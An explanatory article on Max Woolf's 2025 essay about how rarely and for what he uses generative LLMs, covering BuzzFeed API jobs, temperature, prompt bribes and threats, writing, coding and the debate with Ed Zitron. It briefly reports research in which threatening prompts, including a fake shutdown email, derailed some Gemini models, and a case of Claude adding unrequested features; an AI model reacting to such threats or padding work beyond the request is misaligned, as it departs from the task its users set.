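# Max Woolf's "As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often"

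## The essay, its author and its main claim

Max Woolf's *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often* (2025) describes what he did and did not use large language models for. A large language model, or LLM, is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next; ChatGPT runs on one. Woolf was a senior data scientist at the media company BuzzFeed when he published the essay on his blog on 5 May 2025. He discussed small jobs for BuzzFeed, writing, companionship, everyday programming, and "agents" that write and run code by themselves. He was enthusiastic about some of these uses and rejected others. He later changed his mind about agents, and by July 2026 he had a $100-a-month subscription to one (Woolf, 2026, *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*).

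### Woolf and his reasons for writing

Woolf had been building text generators for about ten years. In *The Greatest Threat to Generative AI is Humans Being Bad at Using* (Woolf, 2023), he dates his start to 2015, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a famous blog post about char-rnn, a small neural network that produces text one character at a time. Woolf's first package, textgenrnn, made such networks easier to use. After OpenAI released GPT-2, a programmer called Neil Shepperd wrote code for retraining it on new texts, and Woolf waited for someone to turn that code into a convenient tool. Months later nobody had, he recalled in *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2*, so he did it himself and called the tool gpt-2-simple. He later wrote simpleaichat, for programs that talk to chat models. He wrote in 2023 that his motives for this work were fun and "improving shitposting".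 His GitHub profile, minimaxir, also features the Big List of Naughty Strings, a collection of inputs that tend to break software.

Woolf's description of himself as an "experienced" LLM user is fair, at least for models that a programmer calls from their own code. Readers noticed that he had much less experience with the coding agents of 2025.

The essay grew out of a personal ethics statement on generative AI, which Woolf was drafting because he had publicly criticised the technology but kept working with it. Drafting the statement made him look at what he used it for. His complaint in 2023 had been largely about how people used the models. He argued that models produce statistically average text and images unless the user works at it, and that far too many users published the first output they got.

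He does not seem to have published the statement. In May 2026 the essay was still the newest entry in his blog's essays category, and his newest post tagged "AI Ethics" was from October 2023. He may have published the statement elsewhere or dropped it.

### The terms

Suppose a newspaper wants a short summary of every article in its archive. Having an LLM write the summaries is generative use. The LLM reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each article is a user prompt, the material the model has to respond to. A system prompt comes before it and gives standing instructions, such as "keep it to no more than 30 words" (one of Woolf's own examples). If the summaries come out stilted, someone can add a rule against the word "delve" and try again, which is prompt engineering. Pasting ten thousand articles into a chat window would be tedious, so a script sends them through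 the API, the interface that lets a program use the model directly.

Temperature controls how far the model may stray from the most probable next token. At 0, the model gives nearly the same summary of an article every time, while at 1 the wording varies. A hallucination is fluent but false output, such as a summary that quotes a mayor who appears nowhere in the article. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. Two articles on pancakes get similar lists even if they share few words, so a program can find the second for a reader who has finished the first.

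Inline code suggestions are snippets that an assistant proposes in the editor while the programmer types, such as the rest of a half-written line. A coding agent is a model running in a loop with tools that let it edit a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. In vibe coding, a person has a model write software and reads little or none of the code. For example, someone might ask for a recipe app and look only at the running app.

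### The claim

Woolf claimed that he used LLMs less than people think engineers do, that they were still useful to him, and that whether to use one depends on the task. The title doesn't mention the second claim, but his one-line description of the post does: "But for what I do use LLMs for, it's invaluable."

"Often" is a vague word, and Woolf gave no count of his requests. He also cited no survey of what people believe about engineers, so the comparison rests on his impressions of his own use and of other people's expectations. He described quite a lot of use, including scripts that ran a model over thousands of BuzzFeed articles and coding questions he would once have typed into Google. The claim makes most sense if it means that he used LLMs for fewer kinds of task than people would guess from his background.

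Woolf included the word "generative" in the title to distinguish text-generating LLMs from embedding models. On the technology forum Hacker News, a reader called geor9e mocked the headline for implying that non-generative LLMs exist. Woolf, who posts there as minimaxir, replied that they do. He admitted that the headline would flow better without the word, but he wanted to avoid a "semantics war". An embedding model is technically an LLM with a different last stage, which outputs a list of numbers instead of scoring the possible next tokens. BuzzFeed used embeddings to find similar articles and build recommendation systems, and Woolf found them as useful as text generation in his job. He gave them only one paragraph in the essay and put off the details because his subject was generative LLMs. He would have looked like a considerably heavier LLM user if he had counted embeddings.

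Woolf's general rule is that an LLM is one tool in a toolbox. He compared using one to forcing a square peg into a round hole, which is quick but may damage the peg or the hole, and working without one to carefully shaping a round peg. Forcing the peg is sometimes right, when speed matters and a mistake does little harm. The comparison is clumsy, as Woolf conceded in the essay's last line, where he wondered about asking an LLM for help with his metaphors. But it offers a usable test, which is how hard a bad result would be to fix.

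### The argument with Ed Zitron

Near the end of the essay, Woolf turned from his own use of LLMs to the industry and linked to *Reality Check*, a furious newsletter Ed Zitron had published about a week earlier. Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster, is one of the most prominent people arguing that AI is a financial bubble. Even his critic in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* acknowledges his prominence. In *OpenAI Is Not A Real Company*, a February 2025 podcast episode, Zitron had already argued that OpenAI spent $9 billion and lost $5 billion in 2024, and that its stagnant API business suggested hardly anyone was adopting generative AI.

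As Woolf understood him, Zitron held that the industry is doomed because providers cannot earn back their costs, and that they cannot earn them back because LLMs have no real-world use. Woolf attacked the last step. His reasoning goes like this:

1. LLM providers may lose so much money that their investors never see a return. Woolf did not dispute this.
2. A product can lose money for its seller and still be worth having for its user. LLMs solve meaningful problems, he held, though not on the scale of the hype about artificial general intelligence that would justify the spending.
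3. Suppose the worst: OpenAI and every other provider collapse, and nobody ever trains a better model.
4. The open-weight models would remain. Their developers have published the trained model itself, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Woolf named Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, which he considered comparable to ChatGPT and which carry permissive licences.
5. Companies that specialise in hosting models, such as Cerebras and Groq, can make money on each query. Woolf did not say why. Presumably it is because a host does not have to recover the cost of training.

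Therefore the fall of OpenAI would not be the end of LLMs.

The conclusion follows, but it refutes less of Zitron's argument than Woolf's "strongly disagree" suggests. If the AI labs went bankrupt, model quality stayed at its 2025 level, and a few hosts sold queries to the remaining customers, Woolf would be right, but most investors would call it the crash Zitron had predicted. The two men's real disagreement is over whether LLMs are useful.

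The weakest premise is the fifth, for which Woolf offered no figures. On Hacker News, where minimaxir submitted the essay, gcp123 liked it but objected that running open models "at scale" still cost too much for most purposes. Of the three people who replied, xandrius asked why scale was necessary when a laptop could now run a model with 72 billion parameters, which had been impossible a few years before. Another, imhoguy, put the alternatives at a few dollars for rented computing or a few thousand for one's own machine, within reach of small firms and keen hobbyists. These two replies give good reasons to think that LLMs would survive, but they concern running a model for oneself, not serving the public. Only walterbell addressed the objection directly, pointing out that Cerebras and Groq build chips specially for running models, but he gave no prices either.

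Prices since then support Woolf's view. In May 2026 Woolf found 13 companies offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer open-weight model, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models and hosts. The listed price was $0.10 per million tokens of input. Through DeepSeek's own service the effective price was about $0.018, because DeepSeek charges very little for input it has processed earlier in a conversation. According to an older post by Woolf, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2021 and $2 for the first ChatGPT API in March 2023. Low prices do not prove profits, since a host can sell at a loss to win customers. Still, a dozen other companies chose to host a model that DeepSeek had trained, which would be surprising if hosting could not be profitable.

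The licence in the fourth premise also matters. Tencent's Hy3 preview has open weights too, but in May 2026 only one company hosted it on OpenRouter. Woolf noted that its very restrictive licence could be why no others did.

OpenAI has kept growing and losing money. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post about company figures that Zitron himself obtained, puts its 2025 revenue at $13 billion, up from $3.7 billion the year before, and its loss at $8 billion, excluding a charge with little bearing on running costs. That loss was about 60 per cent larger than in 2024. Revenue for the first three months of 2026 was $5.7 billion. These numbers weaken the part of Zitron's case that Woolf attacked, because sales of a useless product do not usually more than triple in a year, but not the part that Woolf conceded. They also imply that costs in 2025 were roughly 1.6 times revenue, whereas Zitron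 had said "two or three times" on a podcast. *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* reports that remark alongside his belief that generative AI is "at its core, unprofitable".

### Reception

The essay received 379 points, which reflect readers' votes, on Hacker News within two days. The warmest response came from gcp123, who had also doubted the hosting costs. He called it perhaps one of the most honest accounts of LLMs from someone working in the field, and found it refreshing that Woolf neither gave in to hysteria about machines replacing everyone nor dismissed LLMs as "useless toys". A fellow data scientist wrote that it matched his own experience. Several people liked the text but disliked the title. One of them, cbeach, nearly skipped the essay because he took it for another of the many LinkedIn-style posts by people who think they are too good for LLMs.

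The user lxe thought the problem extended beyond the title to the essay itself, which read like "I'm not like other LLM users" writing and whose contrarian pose undermined advice that could have been plain and practical. minimaxir replied that he had not explicitly set out to be contrarian, but that the framing was inevitable when the advice ran against current norms. He added that he had hesitated to publish the essay. He wrote that admitting he did not use ChatGPT's website and saw no use for agents or vibe coding could damage his career as an engineer, but "there's no point in writing if I can't be ...".

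That did not satisfy everyone. Another reader, kayodelycaon, blamed the tone. Woolf's phrase "normal-person frontends" was judgemental about the people who use them, and his remark that he could almost always fix the problems colleagues brought him might sound like a claim to be cleverer than they were. Woolf said he had meant the first as a self-deprecating joke, and accepted that the reading was fair. lxe returned with a different criticism, that settings like temperature were common knowledge among experienced users and that Woolf had dismissed several tools after barely trying them. philipwhiuk asked how many users lxe was generalising from, and got no answer.

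lxe was at least half right about the pose. In February 2026 Woolf described the essay as "a contrasting response to the hype" around coding agents, which is close to lxe's accusation. But his worry about his career looks sincere. In 2023 he wrote that he had lost friends and professional opportunities in AI for criticising LangChain, then a very popular programming toolkit, and had lost other friends in journalism and the arts for not criticising AI enough. He called himself an "unintentional AI centrist". By 2025 he was complaining that just saying LLMs have some uses led to harassment.

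Outside Hacker News the response was small and mostly friendly. On the day of publication, a blogger opened *Using LLMs, generally* (2025) with a jibe about taking anyone at BuzzFeed seriously, then agreed with most of the essay and "100%" with its passage on agents. The next day, Conffab's *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often* (2025) recommended the essay because of Woolf's years of professional LLM use. Jonathan Stephens was still sharing its square-peg comparison on 19 February 2026, in a post with the same title as the essay (Stephens, 2026), eight days before Woolf published his account of changing his mind about agents.

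## Running narrow jobs through an API

Woolf's successes with LLMs at BuzzFeed were mostly small jobs in which a script sent a model the same instructions over and over with different material. Put in order, his procedure was:

1. Avoid the chat website. ChatGPT.com comes with a system prompt that OpenAI writes and can change at any time. When ChatGPT became too sycophantic, for example, OpenAI added an instruction against flattery.
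2. Open the provider's developer interface instead. This is a web page that gives fairly direct access to the API, so a prompt that works there is easy to move into code.
3. Put the rules in the system prompt and the material in the user prompt.
4. Set the temperature to 0.0, or to 0.2 or 0.3 if the answers should vary a little.
5. Write a script that repeats the request in a loop, once per article.
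6. Check the output, and have a person look at anything peculiar.

Woolf usually used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which he found less "robotic" than ChatGPT and more accurate on coding questions. In the Hacker News discussion, where he posts as minimaxir, he added that he normally sent plain web requests from Python instead of using the providers' own libraries, which made it easier to run several requests at once.

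### What temperature does

Before an LLM adds a token to its text, it computes a score for every token it could add. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model is choosing a category for an article about airport snacks, and Food has a score of 2, Travel 1 and Health 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 67% for Food, 24% for Travel and 9% for Health. At temperature 0.3, dividing the scores by 0.3 gives 6.67, 3.33 and 0, and the probabilities become 96%, 3% and 0.1%.

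At temperature 1, the model would file the article under something other than Food one time in three, and at 0.3, about one time in 28. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

Lowering the temperature never changes which token has the highest score. If the model wrongly scores Travel highest, it will output Travel every time at temperature 0. Woolf wrote that he used 0.0 "for the most precise results", which is right if "precise" means consistent rather than correct.

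### The three BuzzFeed jobs

The largest of the three jobs was sorting thousands of existing BuzzFeed articles into a new taxonomy of categories and subcategories that the company's curators had drawn up. The traditional method is to train a classifier on labelled articles, but nobody had labelled any. Woolf put the whole taxonomy into the system prompt and told Claude to "return the category and subcategory that best matches the article the user provides". He put the article's metadata in the user prompt and set the temperature to 0.0. He reported that the labels were "appropriate".

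Woolf also used Claude to name hundreds of clusters of BuzzFeed articles, which he had grouped by meaning, presumably with text embeddings. His script gave Claude five articles from a cluster and asked for a title and description that fitted all of them. He called the results "excellent". Five articles may not represent the rest of the cluster, but this would be easy to test by drawing five more and seeing whether the title still fits.

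The last request came from a writer who wanted to check grammar questions, such as whether a sentence needed an em dash, against BuzzFeed's style guide. Woolf pasted the full guide into the system prompt and told Claude to answer from it and cite the exact rules it used. In his tests, the cited rules were in the guide. Asking for citations was a good idea because a writer can look up a rule much faster than they can judge an unsupported opinion. A script could also search the guide for the quoted words and reject any answer whose rule does not appear there.

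Woolf took an hour or two on each job to reach a proof of concept that he could hand over for evaluation. He estimated that sorting the articles without an LLM would have taken days, with much of that time spent labelling examples by hand. LLMs got him "80% of the way to a working solution", he wrote, but the remaining 20%, which was testing, feedback and revision, took longer than the proof of concept.

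Woolf gave no accuracy figures for these jobs. He advised double-checking output that looks peculiar, but that would not catch the most likely mistake in the sorting job, which is a wrong category that looks plausible.

Measuring the accuracy would not have been hard. Suppose the script has labelled 5,000 articles. Someone picks 200 at random, chooses a category for each without looking at the model's choice, and compares the two. If 184 match, the accuracy is 92%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 95%, so between about 250 and 650 of the 5,000 articles would be in the wrong category. That may be fine for recommending quizzes. The sample would be too small to measure accuracy well for rare categories, because only two or three of the 200 articles might belong to one. The checker will also mislabel some articles.

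### Tips and threats

Woolf wrote in the essay that offering an LLM money, or just telling it to make its output better, has a "quantifiable positive impact" on the quality of the text and how well it follows the prompt, though his own experiment had not established that much.

Woolf (2024), in *Does Offering ChatGPT a Tip Cause it to Generate Better Text?*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball that were exactly 200 characters long. He added bribes to the system prompt, from a $500 tip to world peace, and threats, from a $500 fine to a death threat written in capital letters. He generated 100 stories for each bribe and each threat, then 30 for every combination, and then 200 for each of the six best combinations. Stories from those six came closer to 200 characters on average, but in most of his statistical tests, the lengths of stories written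 with incentives could not be distinguished from those written without them.

He then had GPT-4 write a short news article for each combination and used GPT-4 again to grade the writing. The grades showed no pattern, and one of the best articles came from a prompt with neither a bribe nor a threat. He called the overall result "inconclusive" and said he would need larger samples.

Nearly all of the bribes and threats repeated the demand for a response that "follows all constraints". That reminder might help by itself, so Woolf also needed to test it with no money offered.

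Larger studies have since found no general benefit. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested five models on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. It compared a plain prompt with eight variations, including a $1,000 tip, a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy, and ran each question 25 times per prompt. Overall the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant. One exception was a story about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar reward, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost ten percentage points. Another exception was a fake email threatening to shut the model down, which lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they started responding to the email instead of answering the question.

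Scores on single questions changed much more, with gains of up to 36 points and losses of up to 35. Meincke and colleagues concluded that a prompt can matter a lot for one question, but that nobody can predict which question. Much of this variation could be luck. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two batches of 25 tries will differ by 28 points or more about once in fifteen comparisons, and the study made thousands.

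Offering newer models money seems to make just as little difference. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudokus. Each model did each task 20 times per prompt. The models got 68.1% of answers right when told there was no payment and 68.6% when promised a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer. The difference was not significant.

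Emotional language also does little. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing anger, fear, happiness and three other emotions before questions from six benchmarks. The accuracy of three open-weight models usually changed only slightly. They got more reliable gains by training a small program to pick an emotion for each question, but that is a lot of extra work for a BuzzFeed script.

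All of these studies scored answers as right or wrong. Woolf's claim was about prose quality and how well models follow constraints, which the studies did not measure, so he could still be right. But he had no good evidence for the claim in 2025, and the best evidence on related questions is against him.

In minimaxir's thread on Hacker News, fumeux_fume, who writes prompts for systems that check text, stopped taking the essay seriously at about this point. He argued that "ridiculous scenarios" are counterproductive because their effects vary so much between model versions. The Gemini results support him. He did not reply when someone asked him for an example of good prompt engineering.

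His objection does not apply to the BuzzFeed jobs, however. The prompts Woolf quoted for them are short, plain instructions that neither offer tips nor threaten death. Their wording can still matter a great deal. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in a prompt, or in how answers are scored, can produce dramatically different results from the same model. This is another reason to check a sample by hand after changing a prompt.

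### Whether temperature 0 gives the same answer twice

Woolf wisely called output at temperature 0.0 only "mostly deterministic". In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and everything else fixed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

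The chosen answers varied much less than the wording. On questions about following directions, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs 99.6% of the time, but its text was identical only 46% of the time. It was far less consistent on college mathematics, where it gave the same answer every time for half of the questions and identical text for none. Atil and colleagues also found that shorter outputs varied less. These results are fairly encouraging for the sorting job, which output only a category and a subcategory.

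The variation comes largely from how providers run their servers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, quoted an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that batch sizes vary with the load on the server. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

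This matters most for borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift from run to run and found negligible shifts near 0 or 1 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. A banana bread recipe will probably get the same label every time, but the label for the airport snacks may change.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove the variation, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for serving models, that makes it about 34% slower on average. The slowdown would rarely be worthwhile for BuzzFeed. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters in a larger process only if it changes something the process depends on. A reworded cluster description is harmless, but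 a person needs to look at an article that changes category between runs.

### Temperature and hallucination

Woolf suspected that modern LLMs' default temperature of 1.0 makes hallucination worse. His theory is reasonable, since a higher temperature makes a model more likely to choose unlikely tokens, many of which are wrong.

Some experiments support him. In *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), hallucination and creativity both rose with temperature. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model tested, and that some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. But this second test used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall, and a question that a model got wrong at first but right at a higher temperature would not have counted.

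Some results from the largest study, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), point the other way. Roig generated documents from a database, so he knew every fact in them, and asked 35 open-weight models questions about them. Some questions were about people or things that did not exist, so any specific answer had to be an invention. He ran every model eight times at each of four temperatures from 0.0 to 1.0.

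Temperature 0.0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But at higher temperatures, most models invented answers less often and were less likely to repeat themselves endlessly, which happened up to 48 times as often at 0.0 as at 1.0. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek V3.1, which invented answers more often as the temperature rose.

The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the temperature did. In the six models for which Roig compared temperature settings directly, changing the temperature moved accuracy by one to four percentage points, while the best and worst of the 35 models were 72 points apart. An older study, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024), found that varying the temperature between 0.0 and 1.0 had no significant effect on multiple-choice performance, although reasoning and coding performance dropped sharply at 1.5.

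Woolf's theory is therefore too simple for the range he was talking about. Temperature affects which of its candidate answers the model gives, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of LLMs, does not treat lowering the temperature as a way to reduce hallucination.

Roig's test resembles the style-guide job, and its results are a little worrying for that job. When the documents came to 32,000 tokens, even the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the questions the documents could not answer, and good models typically did so for 5% to 7%. The rates rose steeply with longer documents. A BuzzFeed writer would unknowingly ask such a question whenever the style guide had no rule on the point. Woolf said that the citations were accurate in testing, but he did not say whether he had tried any such questions.

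Some newer models do not let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not, though it still succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three runs of the same task. Other GPT models do accept the setting, since the experiments in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) ran three of them at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These cases do not establish what each company's newest models allow, so anyone copying Woolf's procedure will need to check the documentation for their model. If the setting is missing, they can label each article several times and send those with conflicting labels to a person.

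### System prompts, word limits and JSON

Woolf thought that rules such as "never use the word 'delve'" tend to work better in the system prompt than in the user prompt. A reader called behnamoh, who also preferred the developer interfaces, replied in Woolf's thread that system prompts had become less and less useful. He found that newer models followed instructions very well when he put them at the top of his own message, though neither he nor Woolf offered measurements.

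For a job in a loop, the system prompt is still the tidier place for instructions, whether or not it improves the answers. The taxonomy stays fixed while the articles change, and anyone reading the script can tell which text is the instruction. Coding agents similarly read standing rules from a file called AGENTS.md. But if behnamoh is right, avoiding the chat website matters less than Woolf believed for someone with a single question, because they can type their rules into the chat box.

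behnamoh also complained that models have only a vague idea of what 30 words looks like. Woolf's tipping experiment had already shown something similar. Without a limit, GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories averaged 1,834 characters. When he demanded exactly 200, most came out somewhere near 200, with a tail of much longer ones. Part of the reason is that the model produces tokens, which vary in length, so it has no direct count of characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may do better. Still, a limit in a prompt is best treated as a request. If a headline must fit into a box on a web page, the script should count the words itself and ask again when there are too many.

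Woolf asked for his cluster titles in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can easily read. A reader, Oras, warned that merely asking for JSON does not always work unless there are few items to return. He recommended giving the API a schema, a formal description of the fields every response must have, and said he had tested this "with high success" on GPT-4o-mini.

Woolf already knew about the technique and had written about it in 2023. According to Willison, a schema could only "semi-guarantee" the shape of the output then. Oras's advice is still good, especially for the sorting job, where the schema could list the permitted categories so that the script can reject an invented one. This wouldn't catch a wrong choice between permitted categories, such as Food or Travel for the airport snacks.

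## Writing, companionship and everyday coding

### Why he writes his own posts

Woolf used a model to label BuzzFeed's articles but not to write his blog. He calls his style blunt, irreverent and "occasionally cringe". When he gave models examples of his old posts and told them to follow the style precisely, the result was "something closer to Marvel movie dialogue". He also thought that publishing a post made up mostly of words that weren't his would misrepresent its authorship. He tends to write about very recent events in technology, which a model's training data hardly covers, so he expected more hallucinations.

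Only the objection about authorship would still apply if models improved. Woolf wrote that he would still refuse even if LLMs could match his voice. The objection about recent events was already weakening in May 2025, because some models could search the web and writers could paste in the announcement they were writing about. A model still lacks facts that only the author knows. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited LLM-written drafts to sound more like themselves and reported correcting facts in about 31% of them, such as changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call".

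Woolf published chat logs for several of his examples but none for his attempts at imitation. Later research mostly supports him, though. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was very consistent. The models saw sample reviews, and one of the two prompts added explicit guidance on style. To score an imitation, Gupta and Ishihara used text embeddings that capture style and measured the cosine distance between them:

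$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the styles diverge. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation succeeded if it came within about 0.26 of the original.

Most of the models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. All of these models were newer than any Woolf could have tried in May 2025. Blogs also seem harder to imitate than many other kinds of writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which covers more than 400 ordinary writers, models came reasonably close to people's styles in news and email but struggled with blogs and forums.

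### The cynical commenter

One way Woolf does use a model in his writing is to get criticism. When a post is nearly finished, he gives the model the text and asks for five distinct comments in the voice of a cynical Hacker News commenter. For a draft of this essay, Claude's output included the objection that the BuzzFeed tasks were too simple and no more innovative than traditional language-processing techniques. Woolf then added an explanation of why those techniques would have been slower or less effective.

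Woolf prefers criticism to rewriting because it exposes a weak argument but leaves him to fix it himself. The cynical persona should also make the model less likely to flatter him. In minimaxir's Hacker News thread, meowzero suggested another way to avoid flattery: hiding from the model that the user wrote the post.

The drawback is that a model told to write five cynical comments will write five, however good the draft is, so the author still has to decide which ones deserve an answer. The real commenters hardly mentioned how simple the BuzzFeed jobs were, and instead criticized the title, the tone and Woolf's inexperience with agents.

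Another reader, vunderba, lets a model do more, dictating posts into a phone while walking a husky and then giving the model the transcript with strict rules. The model must correct spelling, grammar, repetition and structural problems, keep the original style and the swearing, and never add a sentence. The reader called this "Grammarly on steroids" and said it worked very well.

Woolf's objection about authorship hardly applies to this method, since nearly all the words are the author's own, but his objection about style may apply. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When he asked them to improve a story, all three removed contractions and first-person pronouns and used longer, more varied words. A sentence like "I didn't get it" might become "The explanation was not clear". When he asked them to preserve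 the author's voice, the changes were 32% smaller but went in the same direction.

That instruction did more to stop the models from adding flourishes than from removing informal touches. vunderba's rules are much stricter than van Nuenen's single sentence, so they may work better. But their ban on new sentences guards only against additions, and a missing "I" is harder to notice than an extra sentence. van Nuenen also cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which even prompts that asked only for grammar corrections made writing more formal and less personal.

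lxe, who had objected to the essay's contrarian pose, thought Woolf had "scratched the surface and gave up" on writing aids. lxe mentioned using LLMs to come up with ideas, restructure a piece or get unstuck on a section. When flappyeagle asked for links to resources on this, lxe did not answer. The charge is a little unfair, since the cynical commenter is a writing aid and a good one. But Woolf did not say whether he had tried the uses lxe listed, and his ethical objection does not rule them out.

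In February 2026, after he had come round to coding agents, Woolf still wrote without LLMs, but he had made his voice more sardonic to fend off accusations of using AI.

### Companionship

Woolf did not use LLMs as friends either. Apart from being an introvert, he found it hard to be friends with something that is trained to be as friendly as possible but "habitually lies", by which he meant that it hallucinates. He could write a prompt that made the model challenge him instead of affirm him, but he knew of no fix for the lying. He still thought the success of character.ai and Replika, which offer AI companions, was enough to prove that LLMs have a use.

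Woolf called himself an outlier because treating LLMs as a friend is "the most common use case", but he gave no source for this. He may have been thinking of Marc Zao-Sanders's article *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025*, published in Harvard Business Review a month earlier, which ranked "therapy/companionship" first. Zao-Sanders based his ranking on posts in online forums, where people may well write more about an AI friend than about using AI to fix a spreadsheet.

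Studies of actual conversations have produced very different results. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans and found that only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that emotional conversations of all kinds made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

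These studies leave out dedicated companion apps, and they measure shares of messages rather than of people. Use also varies greatly by service. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) reports that role-play accounted for about half of its users' tokens on open-weight models, though much of that may be games or fiction. Still, ChatGPT has far more users than any companion app, so Woolf was probably wrong about the most common use, and less of an outlier than he thought.

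### Coding questions

Woolf used LLMs for programming when he was reasonably confident that they would save time. Since the original ChatGPT, he had asked them for regular expressions, which are compact patterns for finding text, and he admitted with some embarrassment that this use alone saved him hours. The pattern `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}`, for example, finds dates written like 2025-05-05. Such patterns are fiddly to write but easy to test on a few examples. Testing this one on 2025-99-99 would show that it also accepts impossible dates.

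He also began taking his coding questions to Claude Sonnet instead of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Claude's answers were more detailed and fitted his exact requirements. For another blog post, he needed to combine five images into one using Pillow, a Python image-editing library. One image had to fill the left half and the other four the right half. Stack Overflow has many answers about combining images, but probably none for this layout.

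The difficult part is positioning the images. Suppose the finished picture is 1,200 pixels wide and 600 high. The large image goes at (0, 0), and the four small ones, each 300 pixels square, go at (600, 0), (900, 0), (600, 300) and (900, 300). A wrong coordinate causes an obvious overlap or gap. Claude got the code mostly right, which saved Woolf some tedious debugging.

His third example was harder to check. Woolf wanted to record measurements, such as the error at each step, while training a model so that he could chart them later. He trained his models with Trainer, a tool from the AI company Hugging Face that can run a user's own code, called a callback, after every step. He asked Claude for a callback that would save the measurements in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file.

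Claude's code had useful ideas that Woolf had not thought of. It collected measurements in memory and wrote them in batches, so that training would not keep waiting for the disk. He then asked Claude twice to "make the code better". One new idea was to store all of a step's measurements in a single flexible column, so that adding a new kind of measurement would not mean changing the database. Woolf thought the code was unlikely to work without testing in a real training run, but that fixing it would be much faster than starting from scratch.

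In minimaxir's discussion thread, Snuggly73 asked why Claude had set SQLite up to be safe for several threads (parts of a program running at the same time) and then also put a lock around every database operation. A lock makes other threads wait their turn. The locks are pointless if Trainer calls the callback from one thread, and Snuggly73 pointed out that the callback itself is still not safe if Trainer calls it from several. A short test might miss the unsafe callback because such errors depend on timing, so Woolf was right to treat the code as a source of ideas.

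### "Write better code"

Woolf had tried the same kind of request more systematically four months earlier, in *write better code* (2025). He gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and asked for a program to find the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times, and the new versions ran 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and 100 times as fast as the first. The second new version crashed until he fixed it. By the fourth, Claude had added "enterprise-level features" that he did not need, including a system for logging performance.

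Woolf started again with a system prompt in which he defined "fully optimized" code and threatened Claude with a $100 fine. Claude's first attempt was 59 times as fast as the original program. Woolf told it that it had been fined and asked for more optimization. The next version was only 9.1 times as fast as the original and was wrong because it added the digits of each number in hexadecimal (base 16).

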